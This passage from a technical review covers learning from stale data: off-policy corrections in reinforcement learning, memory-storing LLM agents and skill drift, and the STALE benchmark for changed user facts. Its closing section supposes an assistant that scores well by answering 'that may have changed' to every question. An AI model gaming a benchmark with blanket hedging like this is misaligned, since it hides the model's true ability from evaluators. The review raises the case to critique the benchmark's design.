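| No cap | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Cap of 8 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

With 100 records, the capped estimate is slightly more accurate, because the uncapped one depends on whether A occurs once, twice or not at all. With 10,000 records, the uncapped estimate is close to the truth, while the capped one is still off by 4.2. More data can't remove this bias, which is largest for the actions whose probability the new policy has increased most.

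Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, clips differently, and GRPO uses the same approach. Both compare the current and old policies' probabilities one action at a time, which avoids the long product of probability ratios but ignores how likely the current policy was to reach that point in the episode. A recorded action with a positive advantage stops affecting training once the current policy is more than 1.2 times as likely to take it as the old one was, and an action with a negative advantage stops once the ratio falls below 0.8. The limits vary, but they are always meant to keep one batch of data from moving the policy too far.

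### How old a replay buffer's policies should be

Enlarging a replay buffer gives the agent more transitions to learn from, but the oldest of them come from an older policy. Fedus and colleagues separated these two effects in 2020 by changing the replay ratio, the number of training updates per step of play. They used Rainbow, a version of deep Q-learning with several improvements, on 14 Atari games. The rules of these games never change, so any harm from old data comes from the policies that collected it.

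Rainbow scored consistently higher when the buffer held more transitions, and generally higher when the oldest policy in the buffer was more recent. Keeping the data recent without shrinking the buffer requires more play between updates. To cut the age of the oldest transition in the usual buffer from 250,000 updates to 25,000, the agent has to play 40 steps between updates instead of four. This is practical for a game that runs quickly on a computer, but not for a robot, because each step takes time and wears out its motors.

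Agents have since come to reuse data more heavily. According to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025), top-performing agents now commonly make four or more updates per step, which can greatly reduce the amount of play they need without lowering their scores.

### Delayed answers in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models isolates policy change unusually well. The state is the question plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, and the rule that grades the answer stays fixed. An old answer therefore remains an accurate record, but the current model might no longer write it.

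Training a model on answers from its older versions saves time. If training waits until the model has answered every question in a batch, most of the hardware sits idle while the longest answer finishes. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives an example from software engineering where one round of attempts can take more than 100 minutes. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by having some machines generate answers continuously while others train, so the model has usually changed by the time it learns from an answer.

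Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, built a training system that limits how old an answer may be, measured in training steps. If a new version of the model arrives while the machines are generating an answer, they load it and continue, so one answer may contain text from several versions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained in 14.8 hours instead of 41.0. It scored 42.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 42.0 per cent when it trained on fresh answers.

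Fu and colleagues changed PPO to clip against the model at the start of the current training step instead of the older model that generated the data. Suppose the older model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the model at the start of the step gives it 0.3. The ordinary ratio is already 1.5, so if the answer was good, PPO clips it and the model learns nothing from this token. Their version multiplies the token's contribution by 1.5 to correct for its having come from the older model. It then clips a separate ratio, which starts at 1 and measures only the change since the start of the step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with and without this correction.

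| Longest delay, in training steps | AIME 2024, ordinary PPO | AIME 2024, corrected | MATH 500, ordinary PPO | MATH 500, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

With the correction, a delay of up to eight steps lowered the score by at most one point. Ordinary PPO did worst at a delay of four steps, probably because of one bad run rather than because a delay of four is worse than 16. On the easier MATH 500 problems, the correction made little difference except in that run.

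Zheng and colleagues tested much longer delays, training GRPO on answers at least 256 updates old, with four updates per training step. When they removed clipping, accuracy at first rose well above that of clipped training, and in some runs matched training on fresh answers, but it then collapsed. The old answers evidently still contained enough information to learn from, but clipping had discarded some of it. The clipped tokens tended to be ones where the model's prediction had been uncertain, such as "First", "Thus" or "verify", which often begin a step of reasoning.

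Their method, M2PO, therefore sets one limit for the whole batch. It averages the squared log-ratio between the current and old probabilities of the tokens that PPO might clip. If the average exceeds 0.04, M2PO drops the most extreme tokens until the average of the rest is within the limit. If 990 tokens have a ratio of 1 and ten have a ratio of 3, the average is 0.012, so M2PO keeps them all, while ordinary clipping would drop the ten. Park and Chang's replay check uses the same squared log-ratio but accepts or rejects whole groups of answers.

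The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh answers | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

M2PO recovered nearly all of the loss from delay, or more than all of it. The columns for M2PO and for GRPO with fresh answers also differ in method, so M2PO's lead doesn't mean that old answers are better. Zheng and colleagues tested each model every 50 steps and reported the best result on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores in every column and would hide a decline late in training. On programming problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with M2PO and the same delay did about as well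 as one trained with GRPO on fresh answers. Most of the other corrections they tried at this delay, including Fu and colleagues' method, became unstable early on.

### Whether to clip more or less

M2PO discards fewer tokens than ordinary clipping, and *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also found that looser limits help at first. Widening the permitted range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning from old answers. Training later collapsed, and the collapse began with tokens from poor answers that the current model had already made much less likely. With a lower limit of 0, training can keep reducing the probability of these tokens indefinitely. This suggests relaxing the upper limit while keeping some protection at the lower end.

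*Stale but Stable* (2026) instead narrows PPO's clipping range for delayed data, on the grounds that a fixed range becomes more fragile as the delay grows. A wide range risks collapse, but a narrow one can slow learning from data that are still useful.

Only a minority of tokens may need correction. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) varied how many updates an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made on each batch of answers. Even with 16 updates, the paper's check accepted 80 to 95 per cent of tokens as consistent with the current model. Accuracy still fell for all three training algorithms tested as updates per batch rose from four to 16, but correcting the rejected tokens recovered part of the loss.

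### How training collapses

How much a model changes between writing an answer and learning from it depends on the number of updates in between and on the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the model. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO without extra correction. The machines that generated answers received the latest model every 8, 16 or 32 updates, so the delay rose from zero to just under that interval, then returned to zero.

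Runs were stable when the interval times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. With an interval of 16, for example, a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ was stable and 2 × 10⁻⁷ was not. If the interval doubles, the learning rate has to be halved to keep the product the same.

Lowering the learning rate only postpones collapse unless it brings the run below the boundary. The unstable runs collapsed after a number of updates equal to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ divided by the learning rate, which is 32 updates at 10⁻⁶ and 320 at 10⁻⁷. Many of them improved first, so a run that looks healthy after 300 updates may be about to collapse. With an interval of 32 and a slightly lower rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the 3-billion-parameter model was still stable after about 1,400 updates. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed the same pattern but lasted twice as long at each unstable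 rate, so anyone using the rule has to measure the constants for their own model.

The fit is neat partly because Song and colleagues dated each collapse only to the nearest change of the answer-writing model. They also ran most settings only once. They found that the interval did not affect when an unstable run collapsed, whereas *GAC* (2026) reports stable training without delay and earlier collapse with longer delays, at around step 220 with a delay of 8, 150 with 16 and 130 with 32. Song and colleagues' theory allows for both patterns because it predicts that delay affects the timing of collapse in runs that are not far beyond the stability boundary.

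An obvious warning sign would be useful, but the known ones are imperfect:

- **Less varied answers.** *BAPO* (2025) found that older data made the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fall faster. More tokens were clipped and training became less stable.
- **Similar successive updates.** Song and colleagues tracked how closely each update's gradient pointed in the same direction as the previous one. Near the stability boundary, the similarity stayed low until shortly before the collapse, so it gave little time to react.
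- **A shrinking effective sample size.** Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a delay of up to ten updates and weights capped at 8. The effective sample size fell, then the gap between the old and current models widened sharply and accuracy dropped.

Huang and colleagues use the last of these signs to adjust the learning rate. They multiply the rate by the square root of the effective share of the batch, relative to its value with fresh data. In the earlier example, where ten episodes count as 1.2, the rate would drop to about a third. They also change the baseline subtracted from each reward to reduce the noise from heavily weighted answers. They report stable training with delays of up to 128 steps. On a long tool-use task with a delay of two steps, their method matched the best accuracy of training without delay in about 42 hours instead of 105.

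### Checking that the correction is switched on

A training log can make a run look corrected when it isn't. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and refreshed the answer-writing model only once every 96 training updates. In runs that supposedly used PPO's clipping, scores peaked at 73 to 74 per cent and ended between 10 and 28 per cent. The logs showed no clipped tokens, which might suggest the model had barely changed.

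The software had recomputed the "old" probabilities with the current model before each update, so the ratio was always exactly 1 and clipping had no effect. By geometric mean, the probabilities saved when the answers were written were more than 1,000 times those the current model gave the same tokens. Runs with importance weights based on the saved probabilities and capped at 2 had final scores of 76 to 79 per cent. These runs lasted only 100 updates, so the first 96 updates used answers from the initial model. They show that the correction can work over one long delay, but not how it behaves over many.

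Pan also found that training repeatedly on the same data caused damage that looked like the effect of delay. In a separate set-up with a delay of 32 updates, a fault in the queue made the first 33 updates train on the same 48 answers. With capped weights, the reward later fell to zero. When each update used a new batch, with the same delay, the model learned steadily and reached 67 to 68 per cent. The data was the same age in both cases, so finding the fault required a record of which batch each update had used rather than a log of ages.

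## Language-model agents that imitate stored episodes

Many agents reuse old answers without training on them, so the model's weights stay the same. They store each finished task with its solution, and when a new task arrives, they put the solutions of similar past tasks into the prompt as examples. One wrong or outdated solution may be enough to make the agent fail the new task.

### Copying the solutions of similar tasks

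Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents that work this way. For each new task, the agent finds the most similar stored tasks and shows the language model what the agent did on them. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Agent | What it produces | Test tasks | Examples retrieved | Records at the start |
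|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Code that answers clinicians' questions about a hospital database | 2,392 | 4 | 100 |
| Driving | A car's path over the next three seconds | 2,000 | 1 | 180 |
| Intrusion detection | The type of attack behind some network traffic | 1,200 | 3 | 100 |

Xiong and colleagues compared input similarity, between the new task and the retrieved ones, with output similarity, between the new output and the stored ones. For medical questions, input similarity is the cosine similarity of the questions' embeddings, and output similarity is the score that a code-plagiarism detector gives the new program and the stored one. For driving, input similarity falls as the distance between the cars' states, goals and recent paths grows, and output similarity is exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²), where v₁ and v₂ are the paths being compared. For network traffic, they based input similarity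 on the average relative difference between features and output similarity on the answers' embeddings.

As the memories filled up, the agents found closer matches and their outputs grew more like the stored ones. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copy, because similar questions often have similar right answers. According to the paper's appendix, the driving measure compares the predicted path with the correct path, so it would measure accuracy instead of copying.

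An experiment by Xiong and colleagues on the driving agent gives better evidence. They retrieved the same examples as before but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones, and performance changed immediately. In another test, they added random noise to the paths in the initial memory. Performance dropped within 500 tasks, even though the agent stored nothing new.

### What to store

They then compared four rules for adding records. The first adds nothing, and the second adds every finished task. The other two add a task only if a judge approves the result. One judge is a language model, and the other simulates a careful human by comparing the result with the known correct answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

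| Storage rule | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the initial memory | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store what the model judge approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Store what matches the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing. On intrusion detection, the scores for the first three rules differ by less than the sampling error of about 1.4 points per score.

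The model judge nearly doubled the medical agent's score even though it was a poor judge. It was only the agent's own signal that the task was finished. The agent answered 31.4 per cent of the 2,392 questions correctly, or about 750, yet its memory grew by nearly 1,800 records, so more than half of the added records must have been wrong. They may still have helped, because a program that runs to the end shows which tables and columns to use even if it computes the wrong number. On driving, where the judge assessed whether a path looked acceptable, the memory built with it did worse than the fixed one.

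Few deployed agents have correct answers to check their results against. For some tasks, a test suite for code or a rejected payment can reveal errors instead, but a designer who can only use another model to check results should first measure how often that model approves wrong ones.

### How errors re-enter memory

Suppose a clinician asks how many patients the hospital admitted in May, and the agent writes a program that counts admissions, so someone admitted twice counts as two patients. If the agent stores this program, it will retrieve the program when asked about June and probably repeat the mistake. After questions about May, June, July and August, all four examples the agent retrieves for September could contain the error.

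A small model shows how far this can go. Suppose an agent retrieves one random record per task. It fails 30 per cent of the time after a correct example and 80 per cent of the time after a wrong one. If it stores everything, the share x of wrong records eventually settles where

x = 0.3 · (1 − x) + 0.8 · x,

which gives x = 0.6. The agent ends up failing 60 per cent of its tasks, twice the rate it would have with only correct examples. A judge that catches every error holds the failure rate at 30 per cent. One that approves all correct results and half the wrong ones holds it at about 44 per cent.

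The driving agent behaved roughly this way. Xiong and colleagues compared each storage rule with a version that retrieved the same records but was given the correct paths. The performance gap widened over time when the agent stored everything or used the model judge. With the strict judge, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent slightly outperformed the version with correct paths, so a record evidently doesn't have to be perfect to be a good example.

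An agent can copy outdated information into new records. If a website moves its Export button, an agent may follow the old route, fail, and store the attempt. The new record has today's date but contains the old route, so a rule that deletes records by age will remove the original and keep the copy. The agent therefore has to note which records it used for each task, so that anyone who finds an outdated record can trace and recheck whatever the agent wrote after using it.

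### Deleting unused and unhelpful records

Xiong and colleagues tested two deletion rules. The first removes records that the agent has hardly used lately. If f(t) is the number of times the agent has retrieved a record up to time t, and t′ is the start of the current period, the rule deletes the record when

f(t) − f(t′) ≤ α.

The medical agent used a period of 200 tasks with α = 0, so it deleted anything it had not retrieved during that period. The other two used 300 tasks and α = 1.

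The second rule looks at what happened on the tasks for which the agent retrieved the record. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the judge's scores for those tasks. The rule deletes the record when f(t) > n and

(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_f(t)) / f(t) ≤ β.

The minimum n of 5 prevents the deletion of records that have had only a few trials. With the strict judge, β was 0.7 for the medical records task and 0.5 for intrusion detection. The driving agent instead used the average error of the predicted paths, and deleted records whose average was above a limit.

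The table gives success rates for two of the agents, with the final number of records in brackets. Each column uses the same judge for storage and deletion.

| Deletion rule | Medical, correct answers | Medical, model judge | Intrusion, correct answers | Intrusion, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 (1,012) | 31.4 (1,881) | 63.3 (860) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Disuse | 39.0 (302) | 30.3 (379) | 61.8 (148) | 59.6 (163) |
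| Poor past usefulness | 42.7 (784) | 32.0 (1,818) | 67.7 (755) | 53.1 (1,115) |
| Both | 42.9 (248) | 29.5 (377) | 63.5 (82) | 53.8 (160) |

Deleting unused records mainly saves space. In these four columns, it removed between 70 and 85 per cent of the records and lowered the score by at most 1.5 points. Deleting unhelpful records can improve the agent, but only if the judge is reliable. On intrusion detection, it raised the score by 4.3 points when records were judged using correct answers, but lowered it by 7.6 points with the model judge, which sometimes removed good examples.

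The paper writes the combined rule as the product of the two conditions, each of which is 1 for "delete" and 0 for "keep". This rule would delete a record only if both conditions held, so it would delete fewer records than either condition alone. But in the results, the combined rule left the fewest records for all three agents with both judges. The paper's introduction also describes the two conditions as removing different records, and its version for a fixed-capacity memory applies them one after the other. The experiments therefore probably deleted a record if either condition held. Code that followed the printed formula would keep far more records than the table suggests.

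Xiong and colleagues intend the usefulness rule to remove outdated records as well as poor ones, but both rules can leave outdated records in memory for a long time. If people still ask for the task, the agent will keep retrieving the old procedure, so the disuse rule never removes it. The disuse rule can also delete valid records. If one task in 500 needs a particular record, that record has a 67 per cent chance of going unused for 200 tasks, after which the medical agent would delete it.

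The usefulness rule deletes records that fail often enough, but it is slowest to delete the ones that used to work best. With β = 0.7, a record with 20 successes and no failures is deleted only at its ninth failure after the change, and one with 100 successes only at its forty-third. Averaging only the last ten uses would delete either record after three failures. It would also sometimes delete valid records, since one that works nine times in ten has about a 7 per cent chance of failing three or more times in any ten uses.

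A failure also counts against every record retrieved for the task, whichever one caused it. If the medical agent retrieves three outdated programs and one current one, a wrong answer lowers the average for each of the four.

### A shift that leaves every record true

Xiong and colleagues also tested the medical and driving agents under what they call a task distribution shift, sorting the test tasks into three clusters by their embeddings and giving the agents one cluster after another. Performance stayed close to its level without the shift. On driving, strict storage without deletion did better than the comparison run in the original order. On medical records, the combined rule did better than deleting by usefulness alone.

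This changes which situations occur, the first of the five kinds of change in the opening section. The hospital database stays the same, and a program that answered a question correctly in the first cluster would still answer it correctly in the third. Old records become less relevant, but the similarity search mostly corrects for this by retrieving records closer to the new tasks.

A test of outdated records would have to change the right answer without changing the question. For example, researchers could rename a database column halfway through the test, or change the unit used to store a drug dose. The old programs would then match the new questions perfectly, and experience-following would lead the agent to copy them. A designer can't predict the effect of such a change from the small losses in the reordering test.

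### When the website or the tool changes

The closest experiment of this kind is in *SKILL.nb* (2026), which uses GitLab, a web platform for managing software projects. The agents built their memories on version 15 and then worked on versions 16 and 18. These real updates changed page structure, button identifiers and the order of steps, but users' goals stayed the same. The researchers restored the version 15 memory before each task and discarded anything the agent learned during it, so the scores reflect the effect of the old records without relearning.

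The comparison agents with persistent memory did worse because of what they remembered. The researchers inspected those memories and found click identifiers and layout-specific procedures that no longer matched the site. The paper's method, which formalises only selected parts of a workflow and adds checks before running them, maintained its performance on the new versions. Deployed agents would normally keep learning after an update, so the damage might shrink over time unless they also stored their failures as examples.

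A procedure can also become outdated when the interface hasn't changed. For example, an assistant may have learned to book the cheapest flight when the employer now wants the shortest journey. The old steps still run without an error but lead to the wrong ticket. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) keeps the text of a procedure fixed in controlled web tasks and changes what the task requires. It defines in advance which features of a response would show that the agent had followed the old procedure. The experiment gives the agent its procedure directly, so it doesn't test whether a search would retrieve the procedure or whether the agent could update it.

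Researchers call this kind of failure skill drift, where a skill is a saved procedure that the agent can run again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) emphasises that the change is silent, since the skill's text stays exactly as it was when it worked. Du describes the same problem for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other. When an API changes, stored examples of how to call it become invalid. Du compares the remedy to the way software projects track the library versions they depend on, but few memory systems record versions, according to Du. Another survey, *SoK* (2026), finds hardly any memory systems that look for drift before something fails. It also warns that an attacker could make a skill misbehave by changing its surroundings without touching the skill.

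*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) proposes storing each skill with its assumptions about the environment and checking them against live conditions. For a skill that exports a report, the assumptions might be that the File menu exists, that it contains Export, and that the result is a PDF. A new colour scheme violates none of these, so it raises no alarm. If Export has moved, the check can identify the broken assumption, which makes the repair easier. The paper recommends that people review suggested repairs before using them, especially those that affect logins or data formats.

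Such checks only cover assumptions that someone has written down. If a payment API starts to treat amounts as cents instead of dollars, the field may keep its name and type. A call to pay 50 then succeeds but sends 50 cents instead of $50. To catch this, the agent has to check the outcome, for example by retrieving the payment record and comparing it with the user's request.

Deleting old procedures also has a drawback. In *Closing the Feedback Loop*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues study agents that turn feedback such as market returns into written rules. They note that keeping outdated rules harms the agent, while discarding them means relearning everything when old conditions return. An agent that maintains several GitLab installations faces the same problem every day if some still run version 15. It should keep its procedures for that version, label them with the version number, and retrieve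 them only when the label matches the installation it is working on.

### Checking a lesson against the run it came from

Many agents store short lessons instead of full episodes. A lesson takes up less of the prompt, but the model that writes it has to guess why the episode succeeded or failed. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* measures how often memory makes an agent fail tasks it could already do, and tests a way to prevent this. The experiments cover household, science and crafting games, customer service, and everyday tasks in apps such as a payment service.

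The agent first attempts every test task three times without memory, and the majority of the three results counts as its normal outcome. The researchers then run it with memory and calculate two rates:

- Gain is the share of runs that succeed on tasks the agent normally fails.
- Regression is the share of runs that fail on tasks the agent normally solves.

An average score would hide the difference. The table sums the published counts over all five benchmarks, which contain 172 tasks that the agent normally fails and 649 that it normally solves. AWM, ReasoningBank and ExpeL are earlier methods that store workflows, reasoning strategies and rules, respectively. WikiTrace is the paper's own method, and "lessons alone" gives the agent the same lessons as WikiTrace without the runs they came from.

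| Memory | Failed tasks it now solves | Solved tasks it now fails |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 61 | 53 |
| ReasoningBank | 66 | 53 |
| ExpeL | 62 | 64 |
| Lessons alone | 98 | 39 |
| WikiTrace | 113 | 26 |

ExpeL changed the outcome of about 126 tasks and left the total almost where it was.

Some of these failures happen by chance. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed on tasks it normally solves 9.7 per cent of the time, on average across the test suites. It failed 6.5 per cent of the time with lessons alone and 4.5 per cent with WikiTrace. Both memories therefore prevented more accidental failures than they caused, and the two-point difference between them measures only what WikiTrace adds.

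To find out which failures memory had caused, the researchers examined 355 runs in which the agent failed with memory on tasks it had solved in all three attempts without it. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one and found the first step where they differed. It attributed the failure to memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to a stored item at that point or its actions followed the item's steps.

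| Cause of the failure | All methods | Lessons alone | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 | 15 | 7 |
| A valid item, used outside its scope | 41 | 11 | 6 |
| A valid item, misread or stretched | 45 | 2 | 6 |
| A valid item, followed when a better one was available | 28 | 10 | 9 |
| No link to memory | 171 | 24 | 18 |

Memory accounts for 184 of the 355 failures, or 52 per cent. Under one wrong rule from ExpeL, a task of looking at an object under a lamp was complete once the lamp was on and the object lay beside it. The game requires the agent to hold the object, so the agent failed when it left a vase on the desk and declared the task done. In another case, the agent had a rule to reply by text when a contact texts a request for information. A friend had asked for an online order and a payment request, and the agent dealt with both but also sent him a text. The task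 allowed no new messages, so the run failed.

One model assigned these labels from the agent's stated reasoning. An agent may follow a rule without mentioning it, or mention a rule that did not affect its behaviour, so the 52 per cent is an estimate.

WikiTrace links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full log. The agent starts with all the lessons in its prompt. Its instructions are to open the source when a lesson lacks a detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails. In the lamp example, the original run's log shows that the game continued after the lamp was lit and ended only when the agent picked up the object.

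The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace, which cost 17 per cent more per task than lessons alone. Wrong and out-of-scope lessons caused 26 failures with lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace. In the three text games, WikiTrace scored 10.4 points higher than lessons alone when the agent opened a source after something had gone wrong, and 3.7 points higher when it opened one with nothing wrong.

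Part of the gain may come from WikiTrace's prompt rather than from access to the logs. The prompt told the agent when to doubt a lesson, and the comparison agent had no such instruction. Even in runs where the WikiTrace agent never opened a source, it scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than with lessons alone and reported using fewer lessons. Giving both agents the same instruction would separate the two effects.

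The experiment also qualifies the advice to store only successes. On the science and crafting games, lessons from failed runs alone led to better scores than lessons from successful runs alone, and the two together did best. An agent that copies whole episodes needs good ones, but a lesson from a failed run can describe a mistake to avoid. Lessons from failures were also riskier. On the crafting game, they gave a Regression of 9.3 per cent when the agent saw only the lessons and 7.1 per cent when it could open the logs.

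None of these environments changed after the agent had built its memory, so the harmful lessons were wrong from the start. An outdated lesson is harder to catch by checking it against its source, because the source supports it. The log of a GitLab 15 session shows the button where the lesson puts it, and the click works. The log can still help if it includes the version number or a description of the page, which the agent can compare with what it sees now.

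### Learned usefulness scores

Some agents learn a score for each record and use it to choose among similar records. In *MemRL* (2026), a record consists of an intent, the stored experience and a utility Q, which estimates the return from applying that experience to similar intents. The agent searches for records with a similar meaning, then selects among them by utility. It learns only by updating these scores, and the language model never changes.

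The scores can help predict success. In *MemQ* (2026), which applies Q-learning to a graph of how memories derive from one another, the score of the top-ranked memory had a correlation of 0.64 with success over 480 attempts at automation tasks, or about 41 per cent of the variance. Part of the correlation may reflect task difficulty, because a memory used on easy tasks gets a high score whether or not it helps.

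A score summarises past results, so it becomes outdated along with its record. The update rule determines how fast it recovers. Suppose an old procedure has succeeded in 90 of 100 uses and a newer one has a score of 0.6. After a redesign, the old procedure always fails. If its score is the average over all uses, it takes 51 failures to fall below 0.6. If each result moves the score a tenth of the way toward 0 or 1, four failures lower it from 0.9 to 0.59. *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the maximum rule of Blundell and colleagues, under which a stored score can never fall.

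Fast updates cause a different problem. Once the newer procedure ranks first, the agent stops using the old one, so the old procedure's score stays at 0.59. If the site's owners reverse the redesign, the agent has no reason to try the old procedure again, just as the delivery robot never retried its repaired shortcut. The agent could occasionally test low-scoring procedures on a copy of the site, where a failure does no harm.

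A single score also averages over conditions that the agent could tell apart. If a procedure always works on version 15 and never on version 18, its score will settle near 0.5 when the agent sees both equally often. Even on version 15, the agent may then prefer a procedure that works 60 per cent of the time everywhere. With a separate score for each version, the agent would use the first procedure on every version 15 site and on no other. After an update, the designer can start a new score for the new version at a cautious value, so that 100 successes on the old site don't count as evidence about the new one.

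## Measuring whether agents notice changed facts

An agent that follows an old procedure usually gets an error when a website moves a button, but outdated facts about a person rarely cause errors. If an assistant plans a bike ride to the office for someone whose leg is in a cast, the program runs normally and the plan looks ordinary. Researchers therefore change a fact partway through a long conversation and check what the agent says and does afterwards.

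### A cyclist with a broken leg

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases that test whether an assistant notices a changed fact. In one, a user says they ride a bike to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, so the assistant has to infer that the commute has changed.

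Half of the cases contain a direct conflict, in which both messages concern the same fact. For example, a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half contain a propagated conflict, in which the new message changes one fact, which makes another false. The broken leg is a propagated conflict because the injury ends a commuting habit.

For each case, the model answers three questions in separate calls.

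| Question | Example | What a passing answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Asked outright | Does the user still commute by bike? | Recognises that the old fact may no longer hold |
| False premise | Since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan? | Rejects the premise or mentions the new situation |
| Ordinary request | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Gives a specific plan that fits the new situation |

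Language models wrote the cases, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. Each conversation has 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens, nearly all unrelated chat. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marks the answers. It receives the old fact, the new one and the reason they conflict, and its marks agreed with human marks 95.8 per cent of the time.

The table shows the percentage of answers that passed. LightMem is a program that stores and retrieves memories for a language model, here GPT-4o-mini. The other columns show results for models that received the conversation itself.

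| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | LightMem | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, asked outright | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 30.0 |
| Direct, false premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Direct, ordinary request | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Propagated, asked outright | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 21.5 | 9.5 |
| Propagated, false premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
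| Propagated, ordinary request | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the plain models. For direct conflicts, it recognised the change 92 per cent of the time when asked outright, but passed only 30 per cent of the questions that assumed the old fact. For propagated conflicts, these rates fell to 69 and 14 per cent.

The false-premise questions are somewhat artificial. They refer to "the user" in the third person, as if a colleague who hadn't heard about the change were asking. If the user wrote "since I ride every day", that would be the newest evidence about the commute, and the assistant might be right to believe it. The low scores therefore show that models accept a false assumption, but not how often real users would make one.

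Later work reports higher scores, but for models given extra help. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 short excerpts from the conversation and used additional model calls to check each draft against facts that had changed. This system passed 73.6 per cent of the questions, compared with 68.6 per cent for an earlier version. GPT-5.5 graded the answers, and Chao and colleagues' own judge gave similar scores of 73.8 and 68.0 per cent. This agreement is reassuring about the grading, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the original questions and been graded by a model from its own family.

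*TRACE* (2026) tests a Gemini model on the 200 propagated cases with several ways of managing memory. In one group of 64 cases, the average score was 8.3 per cent with the worst method and 91.2 per cent with the best. Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 46 per cent on all 200 when it read the whole conversation. Scores on this benchmark therefore depend on both the model and its memory, so a newer model's score is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was given to read.

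### Retrieved but not used

A wrong answer can mean that the agent never found the new message or that it found the message and didn't use it. Chao and colleagues separated these cases for LightMem. When they asked directly whether the old fact still held, the new message was among the 20 retrieved records 77.5 per cent of the time. When the message was retrieved, 56.1 per cent of the answers still failed.

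LightMem retrieved the new message for 310 of 400 questions but still failed on about 174 of those. It failed on about 252 of the 400, so roughly 69 per cent of its failures happened with the evidence already in the prompt. In those cases, a better search alone would not have supplied anything new.

The order of the records may explain some of this. The question about cycling resembles the old message, which came first in the results 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.2 per cent for the new message. For ordinary requests, which don't mention the old fact, the old message came first only 25.5 per cent of the time. Yet 78.6 per cent of the answers to these requests failed even when the agent could see the new message.

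Earlier, when storing the new message, LightMem had looked up three existing records that might need changing. The outdated record was among them in 60.5 per cent of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3 per cent of those outdated records for an update. The old record then stayed in memory with the new one, and GPT-4o-mini had to choose between them when answering. GPT-4o-mini is weak at this task, scoring 8.7 per cent when it read the conversation itself, so a stronger model might make better use of the same records.

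### An assistant that doubts everything

All 400 cases contain a change, and all 1,200 questions are about those changes, so the test doesn't measure whether an assistant wrongly doubts facts that haven't changed, such as the user's birthplace. An assistant that answered "that may have changed" every time would pass every question asked outright, because the marking rules accept any answer that treats the old fact as "possibly no longer valid". It would probably pass the false-premise questions too, and fail only the requests, which need a specific plan. Its overall score could reach 67 per cent, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2.

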